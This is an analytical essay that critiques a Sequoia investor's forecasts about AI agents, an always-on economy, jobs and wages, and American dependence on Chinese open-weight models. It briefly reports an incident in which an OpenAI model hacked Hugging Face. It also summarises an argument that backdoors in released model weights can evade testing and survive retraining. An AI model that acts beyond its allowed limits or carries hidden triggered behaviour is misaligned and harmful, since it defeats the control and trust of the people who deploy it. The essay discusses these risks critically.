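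Buhler said that AI was moving from generative systems to agentic ones, and that 2026 would be the year of returns. The forecast looks right for companies that sell AI. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year by early April 2026 and OpenAI's at more than $25 billion, according to MarketScale's *AI startups are proving they can build real businesses* (2026). Sierra reported $150 million in annual recurring revenue from its agent software. These figures don't show whether customers earned back what they spent.

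## What does Buhler argue about agents, jobs and safety, and does it hold up?

Buhler expects AI agents to trade with one another, keep businesses running at all hours and take over most thinking work, while people direct them. He compares the change to the Industrial Revolution and thinks it will be bigger, faster and good for people in the end. He is right that AI is getting much cheaper and that agents will need better ways to establish trust. His case on jobs is weaker, because families had decades to adjust in the history he draws on. He has written little about safety.

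### The agent economy

At AI Ascent in May 2025, Buhler predicted that groups of cooperating agents would grow into an "agent economy". The agents would trade, keep track of one another and know which ones they could rely on, according to *Nature doesn't like vacuum*, ProductGeeks' notes on the keynote. People would work alongside them. For example, a company's purchasing agent might request prices from several suppliers' agents, pay one of them and record whether the goods arrived.

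Buhler said three things were missing. One was a persistent identity, because an agent has to behave consistently over time and remember the person it works for. *Key Takeaways from Sequoia AI Ascent 2025* (Fighter's World) explains that developers can let a model search stored documents or give it more text to work from, but that these methods solve only part of the problem.

Agents also need shared protocols, or rules for exchanging messages. Computers already have TCP/IP, the rules for sending data across the internet. Buhler wanted an equivalent for transferring money and trust as well as information, and saw Anthropic's MCP, a standard for connecting models to software tools, as a step towards it. The last requirement was security and trust, since the parties to these deals wouldn't meet face to face. He expected an industry to grow up around them.

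Events in 2026 support Buhler's argument about trust. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) discusses an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Hugging Face at least knew which company to turn to, and it proposed a settlement worth $100 million to its platform. A reliable identity system would have shown Hugging Face whose model it was dealing with, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack. The company that runs an agent also has to know that the agent will stay within its limits, which is harder than checking who is on the other side of a deal.

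Agents may also be bad at trading. The economist Alex Imas describes an experiment in which each agent started with one good, wanted a different one and could take one action per round. The agents had plenty of time and gave their decisions in a fixed format. Very small groups bartered successfully, but groups of eight to twelve had serious difficulty. Because the agents already shared a format, a better protocol might not have helped much. Money might have helped, because a seller who accepts money doesn't need to find a buyer who has the good the seller wants.

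### The stochastic mindset

Buhler said that working with agents would take a "stochastic mindset". A language model's output is stochastic, meaning that it varies partly by chance, whereas ordinary software gives the same result each time for the same input. In Sequoia Capital's *The Stochastic Mindset*, an essay apparently from January 2025, Buhler credits the term to Gabriel Hubert, a co-founder of Dust. He compares the change to delegating a task instead of doing it yourself. Someone who delegates can get far more done but is less sure of the outcome, and has to learn what each agent can do and which results to check.

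This is good advice for drafts, research and other work that a person checks before using it. It is harder to apply to the agent economy, because errors accumulate when nobody checks each step. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

Buhler calls guardrails a central problem in making agents reliable, but he also thinks agents' unpredictability is useful. His example is the board game Go, in which human players' moves became more original after the AI program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. But a Go player soon finds out whether a new move worked, and a lost game does little harm, whereas a company may not notice for weeks that its agent has paid the wrong supplier.

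### The always-on economy

In Sequoia Capital's *The Always-On Economy*, Buhler argues that within five to seven years, AI will let much of the economy operate outside business hours. He mentions the Super Bowl of February 2025, so he probably means by 2030 to 2032. He thinks some industries have already made the change. Algorithms quote prices to investors at night, software looks for strokes in brain scans when no specialist is on duty, and cameras raise an alarm without a guard watching the screen. He expects customer service at any hour, job interviews at 10 pm, restaurants with automated kitchens and fleets of driverless cars to come next.

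People would keep overseeing these systems "where it matters most" and would handle the cases that AI escalates. Buhler doesn't explain who would do this at night. If an agent meets a difficult case at 3 am, the company needs someone awake to decide. Otherwise, the agent has to wait until morning, which would again limit the hardest cases to business hours, or decide by itself, which would weaken the oversight he wants to keep.

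His account of prices has a similar gap. He expects driverless fleets to end surge pricing, the higher fares that ride services charge at busy times. But a fleet has a fixed number of cars, and demand will still peak on Friday nights. Elsewhere in the essay, he expects pricing to shift customers to quieter hours, which is much the same as surge pricing.

Buhler's leading example of a successful change is financial markets, but the economist Brunnermeier is more worried about them. In a presentation published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Brunnermeier warns that AI makes markets less stable, and that this outweighs the gain in efficiency. AI traders might collude in ways that nobody can explain. Brunnermeier also compares AI agents to a rogue trader, who reads instructions narrowly and cares too little about risk. He raises two possible remedies, which are separating markets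 from one another and using circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Both would interrupt the continuous trading that Buhler admires.

### The $10 trillion and the timeline

In Sequoia Capital's video *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution*, posted on 28 August 2025, Buhler put the AI opportunity at $10 trillion. That figure is the size of the US services market, not a forecast of what AI companies will earn. Pat Grady had used the same figure at AI Ascent for American software and services together, according to Fighter's World.

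AI companies could take over much of this work and still earn far less for it, because the appeal of AI is that it costs less than people. Linas, who writes a newsletter on financial technology, claims that companies spend three cents on AI for every dollar they stop spending on people. Linas was criticising an essay by another Sequoia partner, Julien Bek, but the point applies here too. At that rate, replacing all $10 trillion of services would bring in $300 billion, and customers would have to buy more than thirty times as much work to bring revenue back to $10 trillion. Buhler does expect demand to grow enormously, but the $10 trillion figure doesn't show how much his argument depends on that growth.

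He also argues that the change will be unusually fast. In the written version, Sequoia Capital's *The $10 Trillion AI Revolution*, he counts 67 years from the first steam engine in 1712 to the first factory system in 1779, and another 144 years to the modern assembly line in 1923. For AI, he counts 17 years from the first GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models, to the first "AI factory" in 2016. Measured by the time to the first factory, AI appears to be moving about four times as fast.

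This ratio depends almost entirely on the starting points. In his later essay, Buhler begins the story of industrial production with the Spinning Jenny, a hand-powered machine from 1764 that let one person spin eight threads at once. The first factories came 15 years later. Early cotton mills mostly ran on water, so the steam engine is not an obvious starting point. AI also depends on the electronic computer, which is much older than the GPU.

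| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine, 1712 | Factory system, 1779 | 67 |
| Spinning Jenny, 1764 | Factory system, 1779 | 15 |
| GPU, 1999 | "AI factory", 2016 | 17 |
| ENIAC, an early electronic computer, 1945 | "AI factory", 2016 | 71 |

If the Spinning Jenny and ENIAC are the starting points, AI was almost five times slower than industry. Neither comparison is the correct one, and the dates don't show how fast AI will spread. Recent changes in cost and adoption are much better evidence for Buhler's view.

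He has also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about who will profit. In the 2025 text, he expected the John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie of AI to come from existing start-ups, which would build the specialised parts that every large system needs. A year later, he compared the two men to Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, the leading AI developers and the companies building data centres.

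### Cheaper thinking and more of it

Buhler sets out his views most fully in Sequoia Capital's *The Cognitive Revolution*, published on 2 September 2026, which develops his AI Ascent talk from that April. He divides work into physical and cognitive, and estimates that each accounts for about half of a $120 trillion world economy. Machines took over nearly all physical work in about two centuries. He expects them to do 99.9% of cognitive work in the near future.

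Buhler's 99.9% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it is a share of total computation. He says machines will reach that share by computing much more, without people thinking any less. Accountants still have jobs even though computers already do almost all of the world's arithmetic.

Buhler argues that as the cost of machine thinking collapses, people will buy far more of it, and the extra thinking will lead to products and occupations that nobody can name yet. He compares coding agents to the Spinning Jenny, an early success in one skilled trade. He thinks nobody has yet built the most important product, which he compares to the car. It might be science at machine speed, a personal agent that organises someone's life, or a new way for people to coordinate.

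The first step is well supported. Buhler writes that "intelligence per Watt" has been falling more than tenfold a year. This must be a slip, since he means that the same intelligence takes less and less energy. In its 2025 keynote, Sequoia said the price of model output had fallen 99% in eighteen months, or roughly twentyfold a year. Price and energy use are different measures, and both figures come from Sequoia, but both show a very steep fall.

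For the second step, Buhler cites the economist William Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased Britain's use of coal. He expects AI to increase the demand for thinking in the same way, because so many problems get little attention today. For example, a small business can't afford a financial analyst, and a radiologist has only minutes for each scan.

This may well be true of machine thinking, but it doesn't follow that employers will want more human thinking. Jevons was writing about demand for fuel, not for workers. Farming is a closer comparison for workers, and Buhler uses it himself. The world grows far more food than it did in 1800, with a much smaller share of its people working the land. Human work is safest where customers want much more of a service and still need people to provide it. Medicine is probably like this, given the shortage of doctors that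 Buhler describes. But a company that needs one set of annual accounts won't buy more of them because the price has fallen.

### Jobs and wages

More than 75% of American workers farmed in 1800, and about 1% do now. Buhler argues that this shift didn't cause mass unemployment, because people moved into jobs such as radiologist and flight attendant. He expects a junior analyst who now builds one financial model to direct a hundred of them instead.

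He accepts that many people lost out along the way. Citing the economic historian Robert Allen, he writes that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which are adjusted for inflation, rose only 12%. Allen called this period "Engels' pause". Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. Buhler concludes that wages caught up with productivity and then overtook it.

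These figures don't support his conclusion. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew to about 2.8 times its starting level (1.46 × 1.90), while real wages grew to about 2.5 times theirs (1.12 × 2.23). Wages grew faster than output per worker after 1840, but in 1900 they were still about 10% below where they would have been if they had kept pace with it since 1780. Workers did end up much better off, as Buhler says, but by his own numbers they waited longer than he suggests.

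The larger difficulty is speed, which Buhler raises himself. He writes that a farmhand's son had forty years to become a factory hand during the Industrial Revolution, and that people may have only five this time. Over forty years, much of the adjustment can happen between generations, as children choose different work from their parents. Buhler's four grandparents were all born into farming families and ended their lives in other work. Over five years, workers have to change occupation mid-career, often with mortgages and children. A short transition could also mean a shorter period of stagnant wages, but Buhler doesn't argue this. He says that education, retraining and safety nets were designed for slower change, and he calls this the central policy question of the next two decades but doesn't propose a policy.

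His present-day evidence is thin. He says that demand for software engineers, whom he considers most exposed to AI, has turned upward, and he promised data on legal and financial hiring. One occupation can't represent all office work, and software engineers are an especially doubtful choice because employers may want more of them to build the systems that replace other staff. Total white-collar employment and entry-level hiring would be better tests.

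Critics of the analogy object that workers could leave the fields for offices because machines couldn't think, and that this option is now disappearing. Buhler answers that thinking was never uniquely human, since animals think too, and that machines have already outdone people at other human skills, such as making fire. But this answer leaves open what work office workers could move into.

Buhler's better reply is that people will still have to want things, choose between them, take responsibility and earn one another's trust. For example, someone still has to sign a treaty that a machine drafts. This is plausible, but such work may not require many people. A treaty needs few signatories, and one analyst directing a hundred models may do the work of many analysts. Buhler also points out that people still play chess and run marathons even though machines outperform them at both. Most of them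 do it for pleasure, and many pay to take part, so the comparison is more relevant to leisure than to wages.

### Safety and open models

On safety, Buhler observes in the same essay that the industrial base that built the railways eventually produced atomic bombs. Safeguards came late in the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks people should try to put them in place earlier this time. He doesn't name any specific safeguards or say who should impose them.

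He is more specific in Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which he wrote with Dean Meyer in July 2026. They worry about American dependence on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The share of new adaptations of open models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

Buhler and Meyer argue that having a model's weights isn't enough to prove that the model has no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The weights don't reveal what data the developer used or whether someone poisoned it. Ordinary tests will probably miss a trigger that nobody knows to try, and implanted behaviour can survive further training. Buhler and Meyer don't claim that any Chinese model has a backdoor. They consider the risk acceptable for many consumer products, but not for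 defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure. The reasoning is sound, and it applies equally to American weights, although an American buyer would find it easier to sue an American developer.

The essay's proposal concerns distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit other developers from using their models' output this way. However, Western companies can legally learn from Chinese open models, and some Chinese developers have allegedly distilled American models without permission. American techniques may therefore reach American start-ups through China.

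Buhler and Meyer want leading American developers to sell training rights to approved companies in the West and allied countries. The rights could cover only certain capabilities and exclude the newest models and the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities. The seller could meter and audit their use. Buhler and Meyer also want stronger American base models and tougher measures against foreign distillation. They suggest that if developers won't sell voluntarily, the government could eventually make access a condition of major federal AI contracts.

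One objection is that Buhler and Meyer's plan might not pay developers enough. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, points out that training costs far more in hardware and energy than ordinary open-source software does. If open models depend on distillation, they rely on training that closed developers paid for. Artzi wasn't replying to Buhler and Meyer, and their plan does include a price. But that price would have to compensate a developer for helping to create cheaper competitors, and a developer selling under government pressure might not get that much.

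The plan could also defeat its own purpose if buyers released the resulting models openly, because Chinese developers could then legally download and learn from them. A delay would reduce this problem but make the rights less valuable to American buyers.

Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend, comes up once in these five essays, when Buhler and Meyer note that open weights don't guarantee it. None of the essays discusses loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and neither summary of the 2025 keynote mentions it. Buhler may have talked about it elsewhere. In *The Cognitive Revolution*, he mentions superintelligence and self-improving AI only as part of a dizzying public mood that he doesn't share. The omission matters because his analogy doesn't account for the problem, since a steam engine could explode but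 couldn't find a way around its owner's instructions.

### The companies he uses as examples

Many of Buhler's examples are companies that Sequoia owns shares in. In Sequoia's essay on the always-on economy, he uses Citadel Securities as an example for financial markets, Verkada for cameras and XBOW for security testing. For stroke detection he uses Viz.ai, which he had personally invested in by 2019. He opens *The Cognitive Revolution* with his commute in a Waymo and says its cars have 17 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. In the essay on the stochastic mindset, he names Dust, XBOW, Rox and Harvey.

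None of these texts discloses the investments, though readers of a venture firm's website may guess some of them. An investor knows his own companies best, but Buhler chose these because he expected them to succeed, so they are a poor sample of how well AI works in business generally. Sequoia also has an interest on both sides of the sales discussed in the open-model essay, since it owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which would sell the training rights, and in start-ups that might buy them.

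The firm also gains if investors and customers believe the larger forecast. Dina (2026) reported in *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’*, four weeks before *The Cognitive Revolution* appeared, that Sequoia was making the biggest bet in its 54-year history on AI and on bringing manufacturing, defence and energy production back home.
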